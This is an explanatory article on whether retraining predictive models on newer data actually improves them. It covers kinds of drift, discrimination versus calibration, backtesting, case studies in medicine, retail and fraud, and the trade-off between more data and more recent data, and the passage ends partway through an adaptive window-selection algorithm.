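# Why retraining a model on newer data does not guarantee better performance

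## What retraining is and what counts as a better model

A predictive model is a rule, fitted to past records, that uses the facts of a case to forecast an outcome, such as whether a patient will die in intensive care or whether a borrower will default. Retraining means fitting the rule again when newer records arrive. People usually retrain because they assume the newer model will predict better than the one it replaces. It often does, but sometimes the older model predicts just as well or better.

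A hospital that retrains its model for predicting intensive care deaths every January can ask whether this year's model will predict next year's patients better than last year's model would. Zhao, Shu and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay*, using records from 15 public hospitals in Hong Kong. They trained the same kind of model ten times, each time on a single year of admissions from 2008 to 2017, and tested all ten on patients from 2018. They compared the models by AUROC, the usual measure of how well a model ranks patients by risk (0.5 is chance, 1 is a perfect ranking). The 2008 model scored 0.8516 and the 2017 model 0.8783, so newer data clearly helped, but the 2013 model scored highest, at 0.8809.

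That lead of 0.0026 is tiny, about the size of the variation that the same kind of model showed between random fifths of the full dataset, so it doesn't show that 2013 was a special year. Still, a hospital that had stopped retraining in 2013 would have lost nothing on this measure by 2018. When the same researchers predicted length of stay instead, the results were closer to what one would expect. The average error fell from 2.72 days with 2008 data to 2.62 days with data from 2016 or 2017. They read their results as a case for regular retraining, which the long trend supports but the comparison of 2013 with 2017 doesn't.

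### Ways to retrain

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, simplifies retraining to a loop of training on new data, deploying the model, and repeating. This description doesn't specify which data to use or where training starts. One option is pooled training, which starts from scratch on all available records, old and new, with equal weight. Another is to start from scratch using only data from a recent period, called the training window. Jenkins, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models*, say the choice between these two is usually arbitrary and doubt that either is optimal.

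Another option is to keep the old model's weights, the numbers it learned, and continue training from there on the new records. This can work very well. *Generalization, Cross-ICU Transfer, and Explainability of a Mortality and Time-to-Discharge Framework* describes an intensive care model, trained on the American database MIMIC, that ranked patients in Amsterdam no better than chance (AUROC 0.489). Continued training on local records raised its AUROC to 0.974. The new records came from a different hospital rather than a later year, but the procedure is the same. The known danger is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new cases erases what the model learned from old ones. Ong, Struyven and colleagues (2026), in *Considering the missing science of retraining and maintenance in medical artificial intelligence*, give this as one reason an updated model needs its own careful validation.

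Recalibration is a smaller change than retraining. It corrects a model's probabilities without changing what the model has learned about the inputs. A Dutch registry study, *Mortality differences between ICUs that are regarded as 'in control'*, recalibrates APACHE-IV, a standard formula for the risk of death in intensive care, by calendar year. Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022), in *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, warn that retraining on a batch of recent patients, though common, can overfit and may do no better than recalibration.

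Naive retraining means rerunning the old training procedure on newer or larger data and replacing the old model without further checks. The opposite practice is to train a model once and keep using it unchanged, as a static model. Neither practice includes testing whether a retrained model is better than the old one. According to Davis and colleagues, health care still relies mostly on static models.

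### What changes over time

The reason to retrain at all is drift: any change over time in the distribution that produces the data. Write X for the inputs and Y for the outcome. The joint distribution of the two splits in either of two ways,

P(X, Y) = P(Y|X) P(X) = P(X|Y) P(Y),

and *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) sorts drift by the piece that moves:

- **The inputs change.** P(X) moves and P(Y|X) stays put. The unit admits older patients than before, but a patient of a given age and condition runs the same risk as ever.
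- **The base rate changes.** P(Y), the share of all cases with the outcome, moves and P(X|Y) stays put. Fewer patients die, but those who die look like those who died before.
- **The relation of outcome to inputs changes (concept drift).** P(Y|X) moves. A new treatment for sepsis arrives, and the same blood results now mean a lower risk.

When only the inputs change, a model that estimates P(Y|X) correctly stays correct for each patient, so retraining has little to fix except predictions for kinds of patient that were rare in the old data. Concept drift is worse because it changes P(Y|X), which the model was built to estimate. A change in the base rate that leaves P(X|Y) the same is an intermediate case. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) points out that P(Y|X) can change in this case too. By Bayes' rule, however, every patient's odds of the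 outcome shift by the same factor, which makes a simple correction possible.

Real data rarely show only one form of drift, so *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) reserves the word "pure" for cases where only one part of the data distribution changes. In *Evaluating Model Performance in Medical Datasets Over Time*, Zhou, Chen and Lipton (2023) studied six sources of medical data and could not guarantee a pure form of drift in any of them.

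Papers also use the term "concept drift" in different senses. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020), a survey, applies it to any change in the joint distribution, and some medical papers use it for a fall in a model's performance. The narrow sense, a change in P(Y|X), is more useful because a fall in performance can have other causes.

Drift is also different from staleness, which is the time between the end of a model's training data and the data it is used on. A model can be five years stale in a setting where little has changed, while an event like a pandemic can cause substantial drift within a month.

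### Discrimination and calibration

A model can be better than another in at least two ways, discrimination and calibration. Discrimination is how well a model ranks cases that have the outcome above those that don't. AUROC, which medical papers often call the c-statistic, measures discrimination. For a model that predicts death, it is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who died had a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen survivor, with ties counting half. Calibration is how closely predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, about 20% of patients whose predicted risk is 20% should die.

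A model's calibration can worsen while its discrimination stays the same. For example, a model might predict death from a single input, low blood pressure on arrival, which is present in 80% of patients who die and 20% of those who survive. In the training year, 200 of 1,000 patients die. Low blood pressure is present in 160 of them and in 160 of the 800 survivors, so the model learns a risk of 50% for patients with low blood pressure (160 of 320) and about 6% for everyone else (40 of 680). The next year, only 100 of 1,000 patients die, with the same 80/20 pattern. AUROC is 0.80 in both years because it depends only on how the input is spread among the dead and among the survivors. But the true risk for patients with low blood pressure is now 31% (80 of 260), and the model still predicts 50%. Across all 1,000 patients, it predicts about 174 deaths, but 100 occur.

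EuroSCORE, a model of the risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery, kept ranking patients well while its risk estimates became less accurate. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes its performance on 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. AUROC, which measures ranking, moved between 0.79 and 0.85 with no systematic decline. Over the same period, observed mortality fell from 4.1% to 2.8%, while the average predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6%. A surgeon could still use the model to judge which of two patients was at greater risk, but by the end of the period its estimates of the actual risk were, on average, nearly three times too high.

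When the relationships between inputs and outcome change, the harm to a model may be mostly to its calibration. In a Polish intensive care registry covering 2010 to 2020, *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality* found that 15 of 37 adjusted associations with death differed significantly between eras. Because these changes partly cancelled out, the prediction model still ranked later patients well, and its error was mainly that it predicted too many deaths overall.

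So the answer to "which model is better?" can depend on the measure, and a replay of five years at Perth Children's Hospital in Australia has a clean example. Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model*, predicted which children in the emergency department would need a bed, under ten schedules from weekly retraining to none. Besides AUROC they computed a daily bed error: add up all the predicted probabilities for a day, compare the sum with the number of children the hospital actually admitted, and average the size of the miss over all days. Six of the schedules came out like this:

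| Retraining | AUROC | Average daily bed error |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly | 0.843 | 2.57 |
| Monthly | 0.844 | 2.73 |
| Yearly | 0.837 | 4.08 |
| Every two years | 0.831 | 3.94 |
| Every three years | 0.843 | 5.86 |
| Never | 0.822 | 7.69 |

Retraining every three years ties with retraining every week on AUROC and beats retraining every year. But for staffing beds, the three-year schedule is more than twice as bad as the weekly one. Frequent retraining clearly helped here, and anyone looking only at AUROC would have missed most of the benefit.

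Other measures bring their own complications. The US Veterans Health Administration scores millions of patients for the risk of hospitalisation or death within 90 days. Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, found its AUROC stable over the years up to 2021, while the share of true cases among the patients it flagged as high-risk fell from 18.3% to 14.3%. That looks like decay, and some of it may be: the inputs had shifted and the highest predicted risks were off. But the base rate had also dropped, from 3.8% to 3.0%, and when an outcome gets rarer a flag will be right less often even if the ranking behind it is as good as ever. (In the blood pressure example the same figure drops from 50% to 31%.)

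### A fair comparison

Suppose the hospital trained its old model on records through 2017 and its new one on records through 2018. A fair test runs both models on all the 2019 patients and compares the results. For the test to be fair, the patients must be the same for both models and must come later than all the records used to train either one.

Comparing the score each model got when it was new does not reliably show which is better, because the scores come from different patients, and some groups of patients are easier to rank than others. Van Calster and colleagues explain that AUROC tends to be lower where patients resemble one another. It can also rise without any change to the model. In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) trained a model on data from 2016 and 2017 at another Perth hospital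 and did not update it. Its AUROC was 0.860 on the training period and averaged 0.875 over the next six years, because the patients, or the records about them, had changed.

The other common mistake is to shuffle all the years together and set aside a random portion for testing, so that a model is tested on patients from the same months it trained on. Zhou and colleagues found that this overstates how well models will do once deployed. They also reviewed the 23 papers at a 2022 conference on machine learning for health and found that none took time into account in its evaluation. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* has a milder version of the problem, with a sepsis model trained and tested on patients from 2017 to 2019. That is a useful benchmark, but no hospital could have had the model in time to use it on those patients.

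As a remedy, Zhou and colleagues propose a backtest. For each past date, they train a model only on data available by then and test it on every later period, so each model gets a score when it is fresh, one year old, two years old and so on. A strict backtest also withholds any outcome that nobody could have known by the training date.

### Three claims that people run together

"Models need retraining" can mean that old models decay, that newer models outperform older ones, or that training on more data works better than training on less. People often present evidence for one of these claims as evidence for another.

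Agarwal and Nenkova (2021), in *Temporal Effects on Pre-trained Models for Language Processing Tasks*, distinguish a model's decay from the benefit of retraining. Let M(i, j) be the score of a model trained on period i and tested on period j. Decay is the change in one model's score as the test period moves forward, M(i, j+1) − M(i, j). The benefit of retraining is the change in score on one test period when a newer model replaces the old one, M(i+1, j) − M(i, j). On some of their language tasks, models trained on more recent text did better even though old models had not decayed.

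Retraining sometimes cannot undo all of a decline in performance. At Perth Children's Hospital, the static model's AUROC fell from 0.852 in 2019 to 0.799 in 2024. The model retrained weekly was never more than days old, but its AUROC still fell about a quarter as much, from 0.851 to 0.838, presumably because the patients had become harder to rank.

The Hong Kong experiment cannot show decay, although the paper presents it as a test of stability over time, because it compares ten models on patients from a single year and never follows one model through several years. A single test year can also be unusual. Agarwal and Nenkova mention tweets from 2018, which were longer and named more people and places than earlier ones because Twitter had raised its character limit late in 2017. Anyone who tested only on that year would have overestimated what retraining achieves.

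A retrained model often has more data as well as newer data, which makes any improvement harder to explain. At the second Perth hospital, the models retrained every three or six months reached average AUROCs of 0.892 and 0.893, against 0.875 for the static model, and had roughly half its bed error. But each retraining used all the records so far, so by the end the retrained models had learned from more than seven years of patients and the static model from two. The gain could come from newer data or just from more data. To separate the two effects, Agarwal and Nenkova give every model the same number of examples, and Zhou and colleagues randomly sample the full history down to the size of the recent window.

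A newer model can perform worse than an older one for several reasons. The new data may contain too few relevant cases, records that are incompatible with the old ones, or outcomes that are not yet known. The base rate may have shifted, or the earlier model may have altered the data used to train the newer one. Sometimes the difference is only chance, since two training runs on the same data can produce models whose performance differs by more than the gain from a year of new records.

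## When older models have matched or beaten newer ones

The Hong Kong intensive care test is the most direct kind of evidence on whether newer models beat older ones, because it compared ten models of different ages on the same patients. The 2013 model led the 2017 model by only 0.0026, and a calculation can show how that lead compares with chance.

Zhao and colleagues had 107,653 usable admissions over eleven years, and 18,648 of those patients died, which averages to about 9,800 patients and 1,700 deaths a year. If 2018 was an average year, an AUROC near 0.88 has a standard error of about 0.005 by the textbook formula. The difference between two models tested on the same patients has a smaller standard error, perhaps 0.003, because an unusually hard set of patients lowers both scores. The 2013 model's lead is therefore about one standard error. That model was also the best of ten, and the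 highest of ten scores is usually partly due to luck. The gap of 0.0267 between the 2008 and 2017 models is far too large for chance to explain.

The yearly training sets may also differ in size. Zhao and colleagues dropped 33,251 of the original 140,904 admissions because of missing values, and both the admissions and the missing values may be spread unevenly across the years. A model trained on a year with more complete records has more to learn from, whether that year is early or late. Size probably matters a good deal for this task. A model trained with the same method on four fifths of the admissions from all eleven years, about 86,000, had an AUROC of 0.9070 on the remaining fifth. Size doesn't explain all of the improvement over the single-year models, because predicting outcomes for patients from the same years as the training data is easier than predicting a later year. But the improvement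 is about ten times the gap between the 2013 and 2017 models.

### Backtests on medical records

A single test year can't show how long a model lasts. In their backtests, Zhou and colleagues tested every model on all later periods, which can show whether its performance decays. They also tested whether more data works better than less. At each past date, they trained one model on only the last four periods (four years, or four months for the Covid-19 data) and another on everything recorded so far. As a control, they trained a third model on a random sample of the full history, the same size as the four-period window. If the full history beats the window but the random sample doesn't, the benefit came from the number of records and not from their spread over time.

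The six sources provided eight prediction tasks. The last column of the table shows which training data gave the higher AUROC once the model had aged.

| Data | Outcome | Records | Better training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| US cancer registry, breast | Survival for 5 years | 462,023 | All history, at 8 to 22 years |
| US cancer registry, lung | Survival for 5 years | 457,695 | All history, at 8 to 22 years |
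| US cancer registry, colon | Survival for 5 years | 254,112 | Little difference |
| US Covid-19 hospital patients | Death | 941,140 | Last four months |
| Pennsylvania Covid-19 patients | Death within 90 days | 35,293 | All history |
| MIMIC-IV intensive care | Death in intensive care | 53,050 | All history |
| US liver transplant candidates | Death within 180 days | 143,709 | All history |
| MIMIC chest X-rays | 14 findings | 376,204 | All history |

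On the two MIMIC datasets and the transplant list, models trained on the recent window at first matched or slightly beat those trained on the full history. But the test patients in that comparison came from the last period of the training data, so no time had passed since training. From the next period on, the models trained on the full history did better.

The control, the cut-down sample, explains most of the results in the table. On the Pennsylvania, MIMIC and transplant data, it did about as well as the recent window, so the benefit came from having more records. On the national Covid-19 data, however, it did as well as the full history, which suggests that more records no longer helped the model, a logistic regression with few inputs. Only more recent data could still improve it, and the four-month window did best at every age. On the breast and lung cancer data, even the cut-down sample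 beat the window at 8 to 22 years, probably because the registry had changed its coding.

Model performance on the MIMIC and transplant data stayed fairly steady over the years. Some of the steadiness on MIMIC may be artificial, because the dataset gives each patient's date only to within three years, which blurs any sudden change.

These results show that a hospital that discarded its older records to get a more up-to-date model would soon have had a worse model on four of these eight tasks, and after about eight years on two more, breast and lung cancer. The choice made little difference for colon cancer, and the hospital would have gained only on the national Covid-19 data. Unlike the Hong Kong test, these results do not compare a retrained model with its predecessor.

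### Simple and complex models

Zhou and colleagues also compared logistic regression with boosted trees and neural networks. In a conventional test on randomly held-out patients, the two more complex models did better on most of the tasks, though often by very little. For lung cancer survival, a neural network scored 0.898 and logistic regression 0.894. Logistic regression overtook both complex models once they were about four years old on the lung and colon cancer data, and after seven months on the national Covid-19 data. But boosted trees stayed ahead throughout on the breast cancer and transplant list data, and logistic regression led from the start on MIMIC-IV.

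Holzinger and Colletti (2026), in *Drift Happens*, looked for the same pattern in neural networks. One of their tasks was to tell male from female students in 37,921 American high-school portraits taken between 1905 and 2013. For each year, they trained models on all portraits up to that year and tested them on each of the other years. A large convolutional network, which builds its prediction from small patches of the image, was about 93% accurate on portraits from the last year of its training data and lost 13.7 percentage points on later ones. A small network that treats the image as a list of pixels lost only 7.1 points. Frozen encoders, networks trained beforehand on other images and left unchanged except for a small final layer, lost between 7.9 and 10.4 points.

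Holzinger and Colletti conclude that the features that make a model accurate in its own period are the first to go out of date. They may well be right, but slow decay is a poor reason to choose a model. The convolutional network lost nearly twice as much accuracy as the steadiest frozen encoder, yet it was still 79.0% accurate on future portraits, compared with 57.9% for the encoder. The small plain network was 62.3% accurate, and guessing would be about 50% accurate.

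On their second task, predicting star ratings from the text of Amazon reviews, the ranking of two models did reverse. When both were trained only on reviews from the first half of 2014, a small recurrent network, which reads a review word by word, started with a lower error than a mid-sized network that ignores word order (0.790 against 0.885), but had a higher error on later reviews (1.073 against 0.986). When both were trained on everything up to early 2017, the recurrent network had the lower error both at the start and on later reviews. On a third task, sorting scientific papers by subject, the kinds of model trained on the task started within about a point of each other and lost about three points each.

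How fast a model seems to decay also depends on the year its training data ends. The large convolutional network trained on portraits up to 1944 fell from 97.1% accuracy to an average of 80.2% on later years. When it was trained on portraits up to 1978, its accuracy instead rose from 85.9% to 91.4%, presumably because portraits from 1978 are unusually hard to classify.

### Retail sales

Retailers forecast sales of thousands of products and commonly retrain their models whenever new figures arrive, so they have much to gain from knowing whether retraining helps. Spiliotis and Petropoulos (2024), in *On the update frequency of univariate forecasting models*, studied models that forecast one series at a time and found that updating only some parts of a model could be as accurate as a full update at every review, or more accurate. Zanotti (2025), in *On the retraining frequency of global forecasting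 models*, examined the same question for models that learn from all products at once.

Zanotti used 28,298 daily sales series from Walmart and 15,053 weekly series from online sellers. He tested ten methods, eight of them on the Walmart data, under ten schedules ranging from retraining every week to training once and forecasting for a whole year. This directly tests whether newer models outperform older ones, though the newer models also have slightly more data because each retraining used all the data so far.

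Two measures matter here. Point error compares a single forecast with actual sales, and quantile error scores the range of outcomes that a model considers likely, which a shop needs for deciding how much spare stock to hold. Both are relative to the error of a naive forecast that repeats earlier sales, and lower is better. The Walmart results for a boosted-tree method (XGBoost) and a plain neural network are typical:

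| Days between retrainings | Point error, XGBoost | Point error, neural network | Quantile error, XGBoost | Quantile error, neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.738 | 0.804 | 0.245 | 0.263 |
| 14 | 0.738 | 0.801 | 0.246 | 0.264 |
| 21 | 0.738 | 0.801 | 0.247 | 0.265 |
| 30 | 0.738 | 0.802 | 0.247 | 0.266 |
| 60 | 0.738 | 0.801 | 0.249 | 0.269 |
| 90 | 0.738 | 0.803 | 0.251 | 0.272 |
| 120 | 0.737 | 0.800 | 0.252 | 0.272 |
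| 150 | 0.737 | 0.802 | 0.251 | 0.272 |
| 180 | 0.737 | 0.802 | 0.252 | 0.275 |
| 364 (never) | 0.736 | 0.802 | 0.254 | 0.277 |

Going a year without retraining did not change point error. LightGBM, a boosted-tree method, scored 0.754 on all ten retraining schedules. Quantile error rose by about 4% for XGBoost and 5% for the neural network, and Zanotti confirmed with a statistical test that the schedules differ on this measure. He suggests retraining about once a month where the predicted ranges matter and less often otherwise.

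On the weekly data from online sellers, retraining every week looks harmful. The table again includes the plain neural network, along with NHITS, a network designed for long-range forecasts.

| Weeks between retrainings | Point error, plain network | Point error, NHITS | Quantile error, plain network | Quantile error, NHITS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.554 | 1.705 | 0.806 | 0.992 |
| 2 | 1.483 | 1.680 | 0.800 | 0.996 |
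| 3 | 1.477 | 1.629 | 0.796 | 0.944 |
| 4 | 1.472 | 1.556 | 0.795 | 0.894 |
| 6 | 1.472 | 1.547 | 0.803 | 0.876 |
| 8 | 1.475 | 1.460 | 0.805 | 0.814 |
| 10 | 1.480 | 1.528 | 0.807 | 0.880 |
| 13 | 1.480 | 1.453 | 0.819 | 0.820 |
| 26 | 1.467 | 1.455 | 0.824 | 0.833 |
| 52 (never) | 1.455 | 1.451 | 0.847 | 0.862 |

NHITS had 15% less point error when it trained once than when it retrained every week. This result is more striking than the Walmart results, but it is less believable and too weak to rely on, because several of the methods did badly on the same data under any schedule. Linear regression had a point error above 7, and two of the neural networks scored exactly 1.960 on all ten schedules, which suggests that training hardly affected their forecasts. A model that gets worse with an extra week of data probably has a training problem. Perhaps some of the weekly runs produced poor models,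 and the network trained only once happened to avoid this.

Even on the sellers' data, some methods did worse without retraining. The quantile error of a random forest, for example, rose about 9%, from 1.220 to 1.326.

Two follow-up papers use the same datasets. *The cost of ensembling* (2025) reports that when forecasts from several models are combined, going a year without retraining reduces point accuracy by less than 2% on the Walmart data and less than 3% on the sellers' data. *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (2025) measures how much forecasts shift from one update to the next. For CatBoost, a third boosted-tree method, this measure was 0.120 with weekly retraining and 0.023 with none, while for XGBoost the retraining schedule made little difference. Shifting forecasts are a problem regardless of accuracy, because a shop that has already ordered stock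 has to revise its plans.

### Card fraud

In retail the newer models had at least as much data as the older ones. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (Ozechi, 2026) describes a case in which they had much less. Ozechi sorted 590,540 card transactions by time and trained a static model on the first 60%, or 354,324 transactions. He then split the rest into four windows of 59,054 transactions and trained a new model on each window alone. All the models were isolation forests, which look for transactions that are easy to separate from the others and don't use the fraud labels.

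With a sixth of the data, the retrained models beat the static one by 6.4% to 9.5% on F1, a score that combines the share of flagged transactions that are fraudulent with the share of fraud that gets flagged. This is decent evidence for choosing recent data over more data. But some of these comparisons could never occur in practice. In the first window, the model trained on data from the third window scored best, at 0.30 against 0.27 for the static model, but it could not have existed at the time.

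A more realistic comparison is the fourth window, where the model from the third window was again the best, with an F1 of 0.22 against 0.20 for the static model. It also beat the model trained on the fourth window, even though that model was being tested on its own training data. Retraining helped here, but the newest model wasn't the best. By area under the precision-recall curve, however, the fourth-window model scored highest in every window. Isolation forests depend on random splits, so differences of a hundredth or two in F1 might disappear in a second run.

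### Where the older model clearly lost

The strongest evidence for retraining comes from the two emergency departments in Perth. At Perth Children's Hospital, Williams and colleagues replayed 409,307 visits between July 2018 and June 2024, using the first year for training and validation and the next five for testing. Between 2019 and 2024, the static model's AUROC fell about four times as much as that of the model retrained weekly.

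The bed forecasts diverged much further. The static model's average daily error rose from 2.7 beds in 2019 to 10.6 in 2024, while the weekly model's fell from 2.5 to 1.8. The hospital admits about 38 children a day from its emergency department. Much of the increase in the static model's error came after January 2022, around the time of Western Australia's largest Covid-19 outbreaks. From then on, a classifier could tell new visits from those in the original training year with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99. The share of children admitted also rose, from 19.4% in 2021 to 21.3% in 2023, and the static model predicted too few admissions.

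Retraining every two weeks or every month gave bed forecasts that were statistically indistinguishable from those with weekly retraining, but all longer intervals gave significantly worse forecasts. These results show both decay and a benefit from retraining, and chance is not a reasonable explanation for them.

In the same study, the three-year retraining schedule had a slightly higher average AUROC than the one-year schedule, even though its model is never the newer of the two if both schedules start on the same day. Quarterly retraining had a higher average bed error than half-yearly retraining (3.69 against 3.53) but a lower median error. A few very bad weeks must have raised the quarterly average, as one would expect if a retraining had gone wrong, though other explanations are possible.

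Williams and colleagues ran the other simulation at a Perth hospital that treats both adults and children. The test covered 455,496 visits over six years. Both retrained models beat the static one by almost 0.02 in average AUROC, and chance is an unlikely explanation: the 95% interval was 0.869 to 0.881 for the static model and 0.887 to 0.898 for half-yearly retraining. The average daily bed error was 7.42 for the static model, 4.02 with half-yearly retraining and 4.48 with quarterly retraining. (The paper's abstract has the last two the wrong way round.)

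Retraining clearly helped, but retraining every three months was no better than retraining every six. Both models were retrained on the same records just before the first and third quarters of each year, but only the quarterly model was retrained before the second and fourth. If three months of newer data improved performance, the quarterly model should have gained on the six-month model in the second and fourth quarters. The estimated gain in AUROC was 0.0009, with an interval from −0.0017 to 0.0034, and the other measures also showed no difference.

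Retraining didn't stop the bed forecasts from getting worse over the six years. Williams and colleagues suspect this was because the training set kept every record since 2016, so recent changes made up too small a part of it.

### What separates the two groups

Findings on whether models decay depend partly on which data researchers choose to study. *Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022) reports an average drop of 20% when models face data from after their training period. The benchmark includes only datasets that showed a substantial drop, so this figure, often cited as evidence that models decay, measures how severe decay is where it occurs. Zanotti's two datasets favor the opposite result. He attributes his flat results to stable demand and warns that they may not hold in markets where demand shifts.

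How well an older model holds up also depends on the measure. On AUROC alone, the two groups are closer than they look. The static model at Perth Children's Hospital averaged 0.021 lower than the weekly one, and in Hong Kong the 2008 model scored 0.027 lower than the 2017 model. The large losses in Perth were in calibration, which neither the Hong Kong year-by-year test nor the medical backtests measured over time. An old model in those studies could have still ranked patients well while its probabilities became less accurate. Retail forecasts show a mild form of this pattern, with point error staying flat while quantile error rises.

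Retraining may help partly by adding data. The retrained models at the mixed Perth hospital had more data as well as newer data. In Hong Kong, each model was trained on a single year of data, so the models differed only in how recent their data was, and most of the advantage of the newer models disappeared. But the retrained models in the fraud study won with far less data, so more data is not always the reason retraining helps.

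Retail models also have the advantage that their inputs include recent sales. If demand for a product doubles, last week's figures double too, and a model that hasn't changed in a year will still raise its forecast. But if a hospital starts admitting more children with the same symptoms, a triage model's inputs (the child's age, symptoms and urgency) barely reflect the change.

But whether retraining helps probably depends most on whether anything important happened between the old model and the new one. In 2019, before the pandemic, the static model at Perth Children's Hospital had an AUROC of 0.852 and the weekly model had 0.851. Based on that year alone, retraining would have seemed to make no difference at this hospital.

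## The trade-off between more data and more relevant data

Discarding old records improved predictions of card fraud and of Covid-19 deaths across the United States, but worsened predictions on most of the other medical tasks. Both results make sense if a retrained model's error has two parts. A model trained on the latest r examples has a statistical error because a different sample of r examples would have produced a somewhat different model. It also has a drift error because the oldest of those examples come from a time when conditions were different.

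The statistical error can be large when a model is trained on only the newest data. It shrinks roughly as 1/√r, where r is the number of most recent examples used, so halving it takes four times as much data. The drift error usually grows with r because the extra examples have to come from further back, and it can be large when the model is trained on all the data.

### A worked example

Suppose a hospital wants to estimate the share of its emergency patients who needed a bed in the latest month. It sees 1,000 patients a month, and the true share is near 10% and rises by 0.2 percentage points every month. The hospital's model is the average share over the training window.

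The mean squared error of this estimate is the sum of a statistical part and a drift part:

p(1 − p)/n + (average age of the data in months × 0.002)²

Here p is the share (0.10) and n is the number of patients in the window. With one month of data, the statistical part is 0.10 × 0.90 / 1,000 = 9.0 × 10⁻⁵, and the drift part is zero. With four months, the statistical part falls to 0.09 / 4,000 = 2.25 × 10⁻⁵. The four months are 0, 1, 2 and 3 months old, so their average age is 1.5 months, the estimate is too low by 1.5 × 0.002 = 0.003, and the drift part is 0.003² = 0.9 × 10⁻⁵. The total is 3.15 × 10⁻⁵. (Because these are squared errors, the statistical part falls as 1/r rather than 1/√r.)

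The table gives the two parts and their sum in units of 10⁻⁵. The last column is the square root of the sum, in percentage points.

| Months of data | Statistical part | Drift part | Mean squared error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.00 | 0.00 | 9.00 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 4.50 | 0.10 | 4.60 | 0.68 |
| 4 | 2.25 | 0.90 | 3.15 | 0.56 |
| 6 | 1.50 | 2.50 | 4.00 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 8.10 | 9.00 | 0.95 |
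| 12 | 0.75 | 12.10 | 12.85 | 1.13 |

The model performs best when trained on the latest four months of data. Training on ten months of data, or 10,000 patients, works no better than training on the latest 1,000 patients alone, and training on twelve months works worse.

Now suppose the hospital fitted its model on four months of data and then did not update it for two months. The data are now 3.5 months old on average, so the drift part is (3.5 × 0.002)² = 4.9 × 10⁻⁵ and the total error is about 7.2 × 10⁻⁵. A new model fitted on the latest month alone has an error of 9.0 × 10⁻⁵. The old model is better, even though the share has kept drifting and the new model was fitted on no outdated data.

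After three months without an update, the old model has lost that advantage. Its error is 10.4 × 10⁻⁵, higher than the new one-month model's. At any point, a new model fitted on the latest four months would have a lower error (3.15 × 10⁻⁵) than either, so the hospital's mistake would be retraining on too short a window.

### What the best window depends on

The best window depends on how fast data arrive. If the hospital saw 10,000 patients a month, the statistical part would be a tenth as large. The best window would then be two months, and the latest month alone would give a lower error (0.9 × 10⁻⁵) than the four-month model that is two months old (5.1 × 10⁻⁵). With 100 patients a month, the best window would be eight months, and a full year of data would give less than a quarter of the latest month's error. A large hospital and a small one could therefore need different retraining policies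 even if their drift were identical.

The type of model matters too. Learning theory often measures a model's flexibility by its VC dimension. *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) defines this as the largest number of cases that models of a given type can classify perfectly however those cases are labelled. For a linear classifier, it is one more than the number of inputs, so ten inputs give a VC dimension of 11.

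Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, give the standard result for a model of VC dimension ν when the distribution moves by at most Δ from one example to the next. Leaving out constants, the error is at most

√(ν/r) + rΔ,

and the window that minimises this is about (ν/Δ²)^(1/3) examples. A model with eight times the VC dimension therefore needs a window twice as long, while drift that is eight times as fast cuts the best window to a quarter.

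This may help explain why the national Covid-19 model, a logistic regression with few inputs, did best on only four months of data. It also means that choosing the training window before the model can lead to a poor choice. *The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction* (Capponi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that chooses the two together. On three decades of US stock market data, the method improved out-of-sample R² (the share of variation in returns that the model explains) by 14% compared with fixed windows and other benchmarks, with large gains during recessions.

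After a sudden change, the best window size also depends on how much time has passed. *Drift-Aware Variational Autoencoder-based Anomaly Detection with Two-level Ensembling* (2026) compares windows of 100 to 2,000 examples for a model that detects anomalies. Before the change, window size made little difference, mainly because the model had already been trained. Afterward, the model with the 100-example window adapted fastest, but the one with the 2,000-example window eventually performed best. The 1,000-example window came second and adapted considerably faster than the 2,000-example one. A long window does worse at first because it still contains many outdated examples. Once both long and short windows contain only new examples, the long one does better because it has more of them.

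Finally, the harm from a long window depends on whether a change lasts. In the bed example, the share rises every month. If it rose one month and fell the next, the errors from older months would mostly cancel, and a long window would do little harm.

*Fold Weighting for Cross-Validation Under Continuous Distributional Drift* (Baranovski, 2026) has real data on this trade-off, though for choosing between models rather than training them. Baranovski trained each candidate on a stretch of the past, tested it on the period that followed, and repeated this through the whole record. He then chose the best model in three ways: weighting all test periods equally, giving recent periods more weight, and using only the latest period.

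In fifty years of US earnings data, the best single predictor of pay changed once, from sex to education, in 1983. Weighting all periods equally was slow to reflect the change. Using only the latest period gave the worst choices of predictor when samples were small and the best when they were large. In sixteen years of US flight delays, the best predictor changed with the seasons. Using only the latest period worked poorly there, and equal weighting worked best once there were at least 250 flights a month. Giving recent periods moderately more weight, at a rate fixed in advance, was never the worst of the three methods, so it is a sensible default when the kind of drift is unknown.

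### Letting the data choose the window

The formula for the best window is of little direct use because nobody knows Δ. Drift detectors don't solve the problem either. *When to Retrain after Drift* (2026) points out that they signal a change but don't indicate how much new data a reliable retraining needs. *The Window Dilemma* (2026) argues that even the detection depends on which stretches of data are compared, and that people are unlikely to choose the right ones without access to the process that generates the data.

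Mazzetto and Upfal found a way to choose a window without estimating the drift. What a learner would like to know is how far the average of the latest r examples is from the present distribution, but the present supplies only one example. So their algorithm asks instead whether doubling the window would make things worse:

1. Start with the latest example (r = 1).
2. For every model of the chosen type, compare its average error on the latest r examples with its average error on the latest 2r. Take the largest difference.
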